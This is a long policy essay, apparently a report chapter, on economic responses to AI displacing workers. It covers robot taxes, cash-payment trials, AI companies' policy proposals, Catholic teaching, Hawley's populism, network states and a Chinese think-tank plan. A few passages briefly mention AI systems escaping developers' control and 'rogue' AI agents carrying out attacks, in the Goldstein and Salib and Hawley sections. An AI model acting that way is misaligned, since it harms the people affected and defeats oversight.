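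Such a levy is a simple robot tax, a tax on machines or software that replace workers. It is hard to decide what counts, because a tool such as a spreadsheet replaces clerks but also helps accountants. A tax on tokens, the word fragments that AI models process, would be easier to collect, but it would fall equally on a program that helps an electrician find faults and one that replaces a call centre. Governments can avoid having to define a robot by trimming existing tax breaks, as South Korea did in 2017 with one for automation equipment. Any robot tax also discourages investment, which is why Korinek and Lockwood would mostly postpone it.

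### Prizes, purchases and bargaining

Acemoglu also wants more competition among technology companies and public support for inventions that help workers. The government could offer prizes, or promise to buy a product if it works. For example, an education ministry might promise to buy 20,000 licences at $500 each for a tool that improves results in a trial with real teachers. It would pay the developer $10 million if the tool succeeded and nothing if it failed.

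The effect of a useful tool on employment is harder to predict. If the tool makes each electrician twice as productive, the country needs half as many electricians unless customers want more electrical work. In May 2026 Amodei described an optimistic case in which AI takes over 90 percent of a job and people get about ten times as much done by concentrating on the rest. Everyone would keep their job only if customers wanted ten times as much of the work, which may be true of medical research but probably isn't true of tax returns.

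Workers can help direct automation if they have a say in how their employers use AI. OpenAI wants them to have a formal role and to help choose which tasks to automate first, such as dangerous or exhausting ones. Trade unions have bargained over automation before. In 1960 dockworkers on the American West Coast let employers bring in machines in return for about $29 million and a promise of no layoffs. They had bargaining power because they could close the ports. Acemoglu warns that unions can achieve little if automation is happening fast, since higher wages give firms another reason to automate.

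### If AI becomes better at everything

If the price of the software in the example fell from $62,000 to $30,000, the worker would cost twice as much as the software even with no payroll tax. To make her competitive again under the present payroll tax, the government would need a robot tax of about 115 percent, which firms in other countries would probably not pay. Steering works best when people and machines cost nearly the same, but the price of AI is falling quickly.

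Acemoglu calls AGI an "amorphous dream", but progress in 2026 makes it risky to base policy on that view. Some work would remain even if AI outperformed people at everything, because customers may want a human nurse, teacher or footballer. OpenAI and Anthropic want more jobs in care and education. Crews mocks this as a "pedicure-and-backrub economy" and makes the more useful point that machines may take over many of these jobs too.

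Redistribution would still be possible if nobody could find work, but it would leave owners in charge. Timcke argues that the basic issue is who owns and controls AI. A citizen with a share in OpenAI's proposed fund would receive money, but the companies' boards would still decide what to build and which workers to replace. Replacing lost wages would also require a very large fund. Prospect puts American wages in 2024 at almost $12 trillion. Replacing a tenth of that would take $1.2 trillion a year, and a fund that paid out 5 percent of its value annually would need $24 trillion, more than three times what Sanders expects his fund to hold.

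Money would not replace the standing that people get from work either. Amodei thinks meaning and purpose ultimately matter more than income, but he thinks policy can only give society time to work them out. Acemoglu's plan does better here while it lasts, because an employer who needs electricians has to listen to them. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that people will lose that bargaining power. It therefore makes sense to remove the tax bias against workers now, and to use the influence workers still have to win a public stake in AI before they need it.

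### Companies that write their own terms

Many readers of OpenAI's plan distrusted the company. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a UN office, who calls OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the proposals provide "cover for regulatory nihilism", because reforms this large need years of political work that OpenAI has not offered to do. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects the plan's timing to OpenAI's planned IPO.

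Some of the terms suit the companies. Public money for a right to AI would buy the kind of product OpenAI sells. Anthropic wants citizens' capital accounts, now limited to index funds, to be allowed to hold shares in AI companies, which would create buyers for its own shares after it goes public. OpenAI's lobbying is more troubling. Its president, Greg Brockman, is the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode complained that the fund attacks supporters of policies that OpenAI's plan endorses. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) committed OpenAI to supporting mandatory national safety rules.

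Other terms, such as higher taxes on capital gains and limits on the pace of job displacement, would cost the companies or their owners money. Crews objects from the opposite direction, fearing that such plans will entangle business and government until neither can check the other. That danger is greatest in OpenAI's call for policymakers and AI companies to design the wealth fund together.

Gardels defends OpenAI by arguing that American politicians had left a vacuum, and he finds its plan more comprehensive than anything they had produced. Velasco agrees that governments are behind. Gardels is largely right about the plan's breadth, but the individual ideas were not new. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had already proposed a fund that AI companies would pay for, according to his office. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that she had heard most of OpenAI's themes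 at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. In her view, a way to carry them out had been missing.

The companies' own money does little to fill that gap. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for fellowships, a total of about one dollar per American. In its framework, Anthropic promises to "pay our fair share," but neither that document nor OpenAI's plan includes a tax rate. Leicht suggests that the industry's political money would be better spent lobbying for these reforms.

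## What cash-payment trials show

If AI eliminated enough jobs, most of these plans would eventually have the government send people money. Critics of a universal basic income, which gives everyone regular cash payments without conditions, expect recipients to stop working. Supporters expect them to study, start businesses or hold out for better jobs. Researchers have tested these predictions by giving some people cash and comparing them with similar people who received little or nothing.

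### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The largest American trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago. Their household income averaged $29,900 a year. A lottery assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 to receive $50. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues tracked both groups through surveys, employers' reports to state agencies and a phone app in which people logged how they spent their days (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024).

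In the January 2026 revision of the paper, recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. A recipient's household received $11,400 more a year in payments than a comparison household and earned about $3,200 less, so it was roughly $8,200 better off.

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the results rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Their spells without work lasted 8.6 months instead of 7.8. They became more interested in starting businesses but did not start significantly more.

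CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* interprets the results more favorably, arguing that people in their 20s replaced most of their lost working time with education, while those over 30 worked about as much as before. This is plausible, but the gains in education are too small and uncertain for the trial to confirm it.

Recipients reported spending $284 more a month, nearly half of it on everyday goods and services such as food, clothes and travel. The true increase is probably higher, since people tend to under-report spending and these recipients saved very little. They felt happier and less stressed in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second, which a one-year study would have missed. Their physical health did not improve.

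Vivalt and colleagues do not treat the fall in work as simply a failure, because recipients' choices showed that they valued time away from work. The fall also reduced tax revenue by only about 4 cents for each dollar paid to recipients.

### Three ways of paying villagers in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly sends cash to poor people by mobile phone. In 2018 it began a trial in 295 Kenyan villages, paying every adult in 195 of them. The recipients were in three groups. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the villages about two years later, when the groups had received roughly the same amount but only one, the long-term group, expected another ten years of payments.

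| Group | Villages | Payment per adult | Effect on businesses | Effect on depression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term | 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years | Large increase | Large reduction |
| Short-term | 80 | $0.75 a day for 2 years | Smaller increase | Clear reduction |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500 in two instalments | Large increase, possibly the largest | About half the long-term group's |
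| Comparison | 100 | Nothing | | |

In the long-term villages, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 percent and their earnings nearly doubled, mostly because of shops. People did not work less overall, but they did less paid work on other people's farms and more in their own businesses. Local wages rose.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the differences to the cost of starting a business. A shop needs a certain amount of stock before it earns anything, and $500 can buy it at once. Someone who gets $0.75 a day has to save up, which is worthwhile if the payments will continue for years but much less so if they stop soon after the shop opens. Long-term recipients also put far more into savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot.

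The lump sum did well even though the long-term payments add up to about $3,300 per adult. Michigan Public (2023) reports that Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who did not work on the trial, called this impressive. The result suggests that a poor country with a fixed budget might raise incomes more by giving many people one large payment than by promising a few people small payments for years. Lump-sum recipients had less peace of mind, perhaps because they had put their money at risk and knew that no more was coming.

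Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the team registered its main outcomes in advance, which left it less freedom to pick flattering ones. GiveDirectly's own review, *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026), adds early results from a separate lump-sum programme in Kenya, where recipients were spending about 12 percent more than others up to seven years later. In Uganda, one-time grants of about $375 a person raised earnings for four years. The gains had largely faded after nine years, but after 12 years, during the pandemic, men who had received grants were better able to keep their jobs and income.

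### Forty years of dividends in Alaska

Nearly everyone in Alaska has received a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund since 1982, so researchers cannot compare recipients with other Alaskans. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with an average of other states, weighted to resemble Alaska before the dividend began. They found no detectable loss of employment in Alaska relative to this average. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, either because some workers cut their hours or because new people took part-time jobs.

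Jones and Marinescu think local spending offset people's usual tendency to work less when they get extra money. Judging by how lottery winners behave, Alaska's dividend should have reduced the share of Alaskans with jobs by 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spend the money in shops and restaurants, which should have added 1.0 point. The expected net effect was a fall of 0.7 points, while their main estimate was a rise of 0.1. Consistent with this, they found signs of reduced work in industries that sell outside the state but almost none in those that sell locally.

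A simpler explanation is that the dividend, about $3,900 a year for an average family, is too small for anyone to give up a job. The offsetting effect might also be weaker in a national scheme. Alaska's dividend comes from investments around the world, and residents pay no state income tax to finance it. If a government instead taxed some residents to pay others, the taxpayers would spend less.

### Why the results differ

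The OpenResearch payments raised household income by about 40 percent, enough for some people to take longer between jobs. Kenyan villagers received much less in dollars, but 85 percent of households had gone hungry in the previous year and few could borrow. When people are that short of capital, a few hundred dollars can start a business with a high return, while in Dallas the same money might cover a car repair.

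Cash payments may raise local prices, because sellers who expect richer customers can charge more instead of selling more. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear rise in consumer prices, though their estimates were imprecise. A similar programme nearby had increased them by only 0.1 percent. Rents in a crowded city might rise much more, since landlords cannot quickly add homes. The OpenResearch trial could not test this because its 1,000 recipients were spread across 19 counties, with too few in any one place to affect rents.

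People also respond to how long they expect the money to last. The OpenResearch participants knew their payments would end after three years, and they searched harder for work in the final year. Someone with a lifetime guarantee might leave work for good or have time to finish a long training course.

### Cash for workers displaced by AI

In March 2026 two non-profits began paying $1,000 a month for a year to people who had lost work or pay to AI. They planned to support 25 to 50 workers through this "AI Dividend". They started with $300,000, enough for 25 workers, and hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 by pressing AI companies to contribute. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) objected to press reports calling the programme a basic income, since only selected people receive it.

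The scheme combines cash with retraining, according to an organiser cited by Moneywise. That may well help the recipients, but it makes the effect of the cash hard to isolate, and a programme this small provides little evidence about displaced workers in general.

Many other American pilots have the same weakness. The University of Michigan's *Guaranteed Income to Grow Ann Arbor* describes a trial that paid $528 a month to 100 low-income gig workers and entrepreneurs for two years and compared them with 100 others. In a trial this small, the two groups' employment rates could easily differ by 7 percentage points by chance, so researchers would probably miss a fall in employment as large as the one OpenResearch found.

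*Right on Time* (2026), the advocacy group Economic Security Project's review of research from more than 250 pilots, concludes that cash helps most during transitions such as illness or the birth of a child. Losing a job to AI could be a similar transition if the worker then found another job. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) covers pilots around San Francisco that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. A reporter who followed recipients thought that small purchases that don't show up in economic data made "all the difference" to them that year. The OpenResearch results are a reason to ask how recipients felt a year later.

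### What it would cost to pay every adult

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would have a gross cost of about $3.2 trillion a year, or 62 percent of the $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in 2025. The net cost would be lower because many people would pay for their own cheque through higher taxes.

Suppose a country with three adults pays each of them $12,000 a year and funds the payments with a 20 percent tax on all other income.

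| | Income now | Gain or loss | Income after AI takes B's job | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0 | +$12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $0 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| C | $120,000 | −$12,000 | $180,000 | −$24,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but at first only $12,000 moves from one person to another. Forward Future, a newsletter that supports basic income, cites an estimate by the economists Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach that an American basic income at the poverty line would have a net cost of about 2 percent of national output. That is roughly $600 billion a year.

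The net figure is the better measure of how much money changes hands, but it makes the scheme look easier than it is. B gains nothing but keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar earned, which gives B a reason to work less. The trials could not measure this effect because donors paid for them, so nobody's taxes rose.

The net cost would also grow as AI replaced workers. In the last two columns, C owns the AI that does B's job and collects B's former income. The tax rate is the same and C still pays the whole net cost, but that cost has doubled. Estimates based on today's jobs therefore understate what a basic income would cost after AI had replaced workers, which is the situation AI companies recommend it for.

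### Elections and missing jobs

Donors can set aside a trial's money at the start, but a government has to keep winning votes for it. In 2018 a newly elected government in Ontario cancelled a three-year basic income trial early. In 2021 the US government paid most parents up to $300 a month for each child, but Congress let the payments lapse after six months. Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, describes how a two-year pilot in a Californian city inspired others in 35 states, until Republicans tried to ban such programmes. Iowa and Idaho banned them in 2024. Alaska's dividend has lasted far longer, probably partly because nearly every voter receives it.

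The American trial also took place while jobs were plentiful and low wages were rising quickly, so participants could take a break and expect to find work again. If there were few jobs, it would hardly matter that cash made people slower to look for one. The payment would also have to replace a wage instead of adding to it, and $12,000 a year is below the poverty line even for someone living alone. No trial has tested cash payments on a whole working population that has few jobs available and needs the money to replace wages.

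### Bruenig's case for ordinary welfare

Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, considers much of this debate unnecessary. In *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026), he separates AI's direct effects, such as students cheating, from its effects on who gets income. He thinks the direct effects are hard to predict and will each need their own remedy, but that "well-established social democratic policy approaches" will work for the distribution of income.

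Bruenig has long argued that the main purpose of a welfare state is to support people who do not work, and that a good welfare state already has a benefit for each large group of them, such as children and pensioners. Workers replaced by AI would join an existing group, the unemployed. The government would need more revenue, but no new kind of institution. Paying $1,000 a month to 20 million unemployed people would cost $240 billion a year, less than a tenth of the gross cost of paying every adult.

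The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly recommends strengthening unemployment insurance, which every American state already has. It cites research on telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared when companies automated the exchanges. Younger people found other work, but the displaced operators suffered. Better unemployment insurance suits that kind of shock.

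The weak point is eligibility. BIEN's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) gives the example of a designer who loses contracts without ever counting as unemployed. Most American states also end regular unemployment benefits within 26 weeks and require recipients to look for work. Legislators could change these rules, as they did during the pandemic. But if work became permanently scarce, they would have to remove the time limit and the duty to search, which would come close to creating a basic income for everyone without a job. Bruenig's approach is therefore a sensible way to begin, and it does not require predicting how many jobs will disappear.

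### Income, standing and bargaining power

Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* objects to spending all the revenue from AI on equal payments regardless of need. It calls for a "people with purpose preference", under which governments would steer AI towards improving jobs and create new ways to contribute where jobs disappear. Many voters seem to agree. In a poll Bruenig cites, 54 percent of Americans wanted the response to AI unemployment to be good jobs, and only 17 percent favoured direct income support. Cash would relieve hunger but not joblessness, and Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* opens with Franklin Roosevelt's warning that people who are "hungry and out of a job" make dictatorships possible.

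The trials offer some support for this worry. Long-term recipients in Kenya became happier but felt less in control of their lives, a result Banerjee and colleagues find puzzling. Still, many pensioners are content without a job, perhaps because everyone accepts that they have earned their retirement. A society might come to see other people without jobs the same way, though a payment alone would not bring that about.

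Like Timcke, LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* objects that redistribution leaves the politics of automation untouched. BIEN replies that an unconditional income itself gives people power, because they can leave a bad employer or an abusive partner and still pay their rent. The evidence for this is weak. In the American trial, $1,000 a month did not lead to better pay or conditions. In Kenya, wages rose when whole villages received cash, but mainly because demand for labour grew. Villagers' move from paid work into their own businesses may also have contributed.

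In both places, employers still needed workers. Once machines can do the work, an employer loses nothing when an employee can afford to quit. Recipients would then have to defend their income mainly through politics, but Vivalt and colleagues report that three years of payments had no effect on political participation.

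## Responses that reject liberal premises

The plans described so far would keep elected governments, markets and individual rights, though some would change who owns the machines. Four other programmes reject part of that arrangement but otherwise have little in common. They come from a pope, the American populist right, a technology investor and a Chinese think tank.

| Programme | Liberal premise it rejects | Who should decide instead |
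| --- | --- | --- |
| Catholic social teaching | The state should be neutral about what makes a good life | Governments and communities guided by the common good |
| National-populist and postliberal right | Markets and personal choice should settle which technologies spread | A national government that protects workers and families |
| Network states | People who share a territory should govern it with equal votes | Founders, with members free to leave |
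| State-led distribution in China | Voters should be able to dismiss their rulers | The Communist Party |

### Catholic teaching on work and the common good

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is dated 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII responded to industrialisation in *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIII defended private property but insisted that workers had a right to form unions and to earn a living wage. In 1981 John Paul II added that labour comes before capital, because people made the machines and the machines exist to serve them. He also favoured giving workers a share in the ownership of their firms, an idea close to universal basic capital.

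In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (October 2026), Leo XIV quoted the encyclical's claim that AI systems have no experiences and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Work belongs in that list because Catholic teaching treats it as part of a person's dignity as well as a source of income. On this view, a society that paid everyone generously but left most people with nothing useful to do would still have failed them. Many liberals would also find this sad but would hesitate to let the state decide what people need to flourish.

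The tradition also holds that decisions belong at the lowest level capable of making them, a principle called subsidiarity. Applied to AI, it might let a hospital's staff decide how to use software that reads scans, while a national regulator checked that the software was safe. An international body would handle dangers that cross borders, because no smaller body could. Subsidiarity is therefore compatible with strong global institutions, and in 2009 Benedict XVI called for a world political authority bound by law and by this principle.

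Leo made his October remarks to AI researchers at a meeting that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life organised with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark took part. Leo told the researchers that many of the right ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight, and ways to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy.

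Leo said that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control, and that people have a duty to refuse some applications. He urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at their November meeting in Geneva. He also said that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge, especially for those most in need. Governments would still have to decide what taxes and spending this requires.

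Leo also opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could hide the people responsible and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". If a company set up a trading agent as a legal person with $50,000 of its own, and the agent caused losses of $5 million, the victims might recover only the $50,000. Goldstein and Salib have argued elsewhere that AI systems with property and contract rights would have something to lose, and therefore a reason to keep their agreements. Their argument is most convincing for a system that has escaped everyone's control, since the victims might have nobody else to sue. When the developer is known, Leo's position seems better because it leaves the cost with someone who could have prevented the harm.

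A standing objection to this kind of politics is that somebody has to define the common good for people who disagree about it. Austria's chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss drew on Catholic social teaching for the constitution he imposed in 1934, after shutting down parliament and banning rival parties. The Church has since accepted religious freedom and endorsed democracy. In *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (August 2026) called human dignity and AI one of the defining questions of the age. The National Catholic Reporter quotes him asking legislators to protect privacy and fundamental rights, strengthen democratic institutions and make sure that "no single ideology or interest" dictates the values in AI systems.

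Leo relies heavily on liberal tools, and his last request is close to the neutrality that his tradition used to reject. His main difference with liberals is over consent. If workers freely accepted a generous payment to let machines replace them, most liberals would see no problem, but under Catholic teaching the effect on the workers would still matter.

### The populist case against AI companies and global bodies

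Postliberalism holds that politics should pursue a substantive common good instead of chiefly protecting individual choice. It has Catholic roots, but its American version is much more nationalist. The political theorist Patrick Deneen argues in *Regime Change* (2023) that liberal elites on both left and right used free markets and personal freedom to dissolve the communities ordinary people relied on. He wants a new elite that shares ordinary people's interests, a much larger House of Representatives, and federal agencies spread across the country. His complaint applies well to AI companies, since a few rich people in one part of California are changing many people's work without consulting them.

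Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has introduced bills based on this complaint. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism conference, he attacked AI leaders as transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. He had already called for the abolition of the World Trade Organization in 2020, blaming it for lost American jobs and the rise of China. Hawley objects to both AI companies and global bodies because they let people whom American workers never elected decide what happens to American work.

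Josh Hawley's answer to the risks of AI is surprisingly conventional. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test the most advanced models and that developers who deployed one without taking part be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to study options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Hawley and another Democrat, Dick Durbin, backed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers whose lack of reasonable care harmed them. Reason (2025) notes that the harms would include emotional distress, and that nobody knows how far constitutional protection of free speech covers AI companies.

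The Hugging Face attack made such bills more attractive. By mid-September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Two weeks later Hawley announced legislation at a Senate hearing that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Like Hawley, the Trump administration dislikes global bodies, but it is much less hostile to the companies.

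Licensing, liability and courts are liberal tools. Hawley's rejection of global bodies matters more, because an American statute cannot stop a developer in another country from losing control of a model. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off nearly all exchange of AI technology with China. The bill might slow Chinese developers, but it would also make it harder for the two countries to learn about each other's accidents.

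### A human in every driverless vehicle

Hawley departs furthest from liberal economics on driverless vehicles. His draft bill would require a "human safety operator" behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle at all times, according to Reason's *MAGA Conservatives, Unions Want To Crush Driverless Trucks* (2025). Software could still drive, but companies would have to pay someone to be in the vehicle. *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025), from the office of Representative Kevin Mullin, quotes Hawley as wanting AI that "aids human workers, but doesn't replace them". Acemoglu wants much the same result, but through taxes, prizes and bargaining instead of a ban.

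The rule would redistribute money from customers to drivers. About 2 million Americans drive heavy trucks, and they cost their employers very roughly $70,000 each with benefits, or $140 billion a year. If free software could replace all of them, the rule would cost each American about $410 a year. The true cost would be lower because driverless trucks also need sensors, maintenance and remote staff. Unlike people living on government payments, the drivers would keep some power to strike. Trucking also suits a ban better than most jobs because the work has to happen on American roads, whereas firms could send their books abroad if Congress banned AI bookkeeping.

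The rule does not help people in other occupations. For them, Hawley has proposed a higher minimum wage and, in 2025, a rebate of at least $600 per person from tariff revenue, but neither would replace a lost salary.

Opponents say the ban would lead to more deaths. By March 2025 Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 71 million miles without a human driver. The Cato Institute's *Josh Hawley's Anti-Driverless Cars Policy Would Kill a Lot of People* reports that they had reduced accidents by more than 78 percent in every category examined, and calculates that a similar reduction nationwide would save more than 30,000 lives a year.

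That number is much less certain than the fall in accidents. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would have had roughly one fatal crash over Waymo's distance. One expected crash is too few to measure a reduction. Waymo's cars also drove mostly on city streets, while many fatal crashes happen on rural roads. But even if the true figure were 10,000 lives a year, that would be a great many lives to lose to protect jobs.

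Hawley could reply that his rule lets the software drive, so it could still bring the safety benefit. But that benefit would arrive more slowly because companies would save little by buying the software. A narrower ban that covered only trucks would be easier to defend. It would protect most of the long-distance jobs while still allowing software to make cars safer, and crashes involving large trucks account for about 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year.

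R Street Institute's *D.C. Republicans cast principles aside for stone age neo-Luddism* also argues that the trucking industry needs driverless trucks. It cites the American Trucking Associations, which in 2021 estimated a shortage of 80,000 drivers and thought it could double by 2030. The association represents employers, who could presumably attract more drivers by raising pay. In *Despite welcome reform, the war on America's truckers rages on*, published by the right-wing outlet Blaze Media, Magill (2026) accuses the association of lobbying against the drivers it celebrates once a year. Magill also blames Republicans for making way for driverless trucks.

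The Teamsters union, an ally of the drivers, has so far failed to get similar rules enacted even in liberal states, Reason reports. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks were moving from testing to deployment by August 2026 despite public wariness and lawsuits.

### Leaving the state behind

While populists want the nation to control new technology, Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wants to make it easier to leave the nation. His book *The Network State* (2022) describes how an online community could become a country. A founder gathers people around one moral cause, such as giving up sugar or escaping medical regulators. The members learn to act together, adopt a cryptocurrency and buy buildings in many countries. When they have enough people, money and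 land, they ask an existing government to recognise them.

Srinivasan relies mainly on members' freedom to leave, rather than their votes, to check a founder's power. A founder who governs badly loses members. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving one organisation for another "exit", and complaining or voting to change it "voice". Exit works well for a programmer with savings and a good passport, but her mother in a care home cannot easily leave, and no community has to admit someone who can't pay.

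Inequality could grow if AI made many people poorer. Srinivasan's Network School, which opened in Malaysia in 2024, initially charged $1,000 a month for a shared room. A network state could pay its members a basic income, but wealthy members could leave if they disliked the taxes.

The idea also does little to reduce catastrophic risk. Srinivasan expects many rival AI systems instead of a single all-powerful one, but rivalry among them gives little protection against an engineered virus. More jurisdictions would give reckless developers more places to go. Training a frontier model takes too much electricity for most small towns, but a company could use a friendly town to hold its patents, book its profits or run experiments forbidden elsewhere.

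### Próspera in Honduras

The most instructive attempt at private government so far is Próspera, a small town that an American company began building on the Honduran island of Roatán before Srinivasan wrote his book. Honduras passed a law for self-governing zones in 2011, but its Supreme Court struck it down in 2012. Two months later, Congress dismissed four of the judges, officially over a different ruling, and then changed the constitution to allow a new version of the law.

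Próspera has a nine-member council, and the company appoints four of the members. Decisions need a two-thirds majority of six votes, so the company can block any decision. Firms can choose to follow the regulations of various foreign countries or propose their own, provided they carry insurance, and private arbitrators settle disputes. These rules attracted companies offering experimental gene therapies. Insurance and lawsuits may work tolerably well for a patient who volunteers for treatment, but, like liability elsewhere, they are weak when the possible harm is enormous.

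Taxes in Próspera are very low. A company with revenue of $10 million and a profit of $2 million would owe about $500,000 under Honduras's normal 25 percent tax on profits. Próspera taxes revenue at 1 percent, so the same company would owe $100,000 there. The zone has to pass 12 percent of its tax revenue to the Honduran state, which would receive $12,000 of that.

After a change of government, the Honduran Congress voted unanimously in 2022 to repeal the zone law, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. Próspera's developer demanded about $10.8 billion in compensation under a trade treaty between the United States and Central American countries, partly for profits it had expected to make. That is roughly $1,000 per Honduran, in a country where annual income per person is a little over $3,000. In 2025 the arbitrators let the claim proceed, although Honduras had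 withdrawn from the World Bank body that administers such cases.

A project meant to escape politics thus came to depend on a treaty and an international tribunal, both parts of the globalist framework. It also used the liberal tools of property and contract. But it rejected the right of Honduran voters to change their minds, since the company claimed a guarantee that the zone's rules would last for decades. Residents of Crawfish Rock, the poor village next door, feared losing their land, although the company promised never to seize it.

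Defenders of such zones reasonably reply that Honduran institutions were often corrupt, so investors had good reason to want other courts. Juan Orlando Hernández, the politician who promoted the zones most strongly, was convicted of drug trafficking in the United States in 2024 before Trump pardoned him. Supporters also point to Shenzhen, which grew from a poor area beside Hong Kong into one of the world's richest manufacturing cities after China made it a special economic zone in 1980. But China's government kept full control of Shenzhen and could have closed it at any time. Its success supports experiments within a state, but it is little evidence of what happens when investors try to put the rules beyond that state's reach.

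### The Pangoal proposal for China

On 6 July 2026 the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai published a proposal that would give the state a much larger role. A research group at the Pangoal Institution, a Beijing think tank, offered it as a framework for discussion, and it is not government policy.

The group imagines a "society of contented work" in which very few people make breakthroughs, some provide public services such as teaching and medicine, and the great majority work little or not at all. In such a society, wages could no longer support most people. The group argues that labour's share of income has fallen worldwide since the early 1980s, and that much of the lost share went to monopoly profits at a few superstar firms.

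It proposes to share income in three layers, which it compares to the foundation, pillars and roof of a building. The foundation is free or nearly free basic services, starting with health and education and extending to housing, transport and internet access. The pillars are a regular cash dividend for every citizen. The roof is a sovereign wealth fund that would pay for the dividend and hold stakes in AI companies, computing centres, chips and energy. Money for the fund could come from taxes on capital and windfall profits, advance pledges by companies, compensation for the public's data, and direct public investment.

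Most of these ideas, including the windfall clause and the fund that Sanders wants, come from the international debate. Pangoal's group adds an unusual proposal to separate control from income, under which successful entrepreneurs would keep control of their companies but their personal gains above some limit would go to the public. Sanders, by contrast, wants the public to vote its shares. The group also recommends extra help for hard-hit workers such as clerks and junior programmers, public honours for disappearing occupations, and money for community life in places that lose their industry.

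The group gives no amounts. A modest dividend of 1,000 yuan (about $140) a month for 1.4 billion people would cost 16.8 trillion yuan a year, or 12 percent of China's output in 2025. A fund that paid out 5 percent a year would need to hold 336 trillion yuan, about 2.4 times that output. China's non-financial state companies made about 4.4 trillion yuan in profit in 2024, which would give each citizen only about 260 yuan a month if they paid out all of it. As with the Sanders fund, AI would have to make the economy much larger before the dividend could replace wages.

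The proposal treats risk mainly as a matter of social division. The Chinese government handles other risks separately. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment before offering many public chatbots. This gives officials a power over releases that Amodei wants American regulators to have. But the Chinese rules largely target political content, so a model could pass the assessment and still be dangerous in other ways.

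### What the Chinese state has done for displaced workers

Chinese policy is more cautious about cash payments. In 2021 Xi Jinping warned that "common prosperity", his slogan for reducing inequality, must not lead to a welfare system that supports idle people. The state has since made some broad payments, such as a 2025 subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. The minimum basic pension for rural and other residents without an employer's scheme was only 143 yuan a month that year. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government set a target of 70 percent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027, but it also told officials to assess the risks to employment.

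Labour law has protected workers more directly. In December 2025 Beijing officials publicised the case of a map-data worker whose employer had dismissed him after switching to AI. The arbitrators ruled that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so this was not the kind of unforeseeable change that justifies dismissal. Someone with ten years' service who earns 10,000 yuan a month would normally get 100,000 yuan for a lawful dismissal of this kind and 200,000 yuan for an unlawful one.

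This makes automation more expensive without banning it, and it is stronger than the protection most American workers have. But it covers only people with regular employment contracts. The government has counted about 200 million people in flexible work, including delivery riders and drivers, and a company can replace many of them without dismissing anyone. It also does little for young people whom firms never hire.

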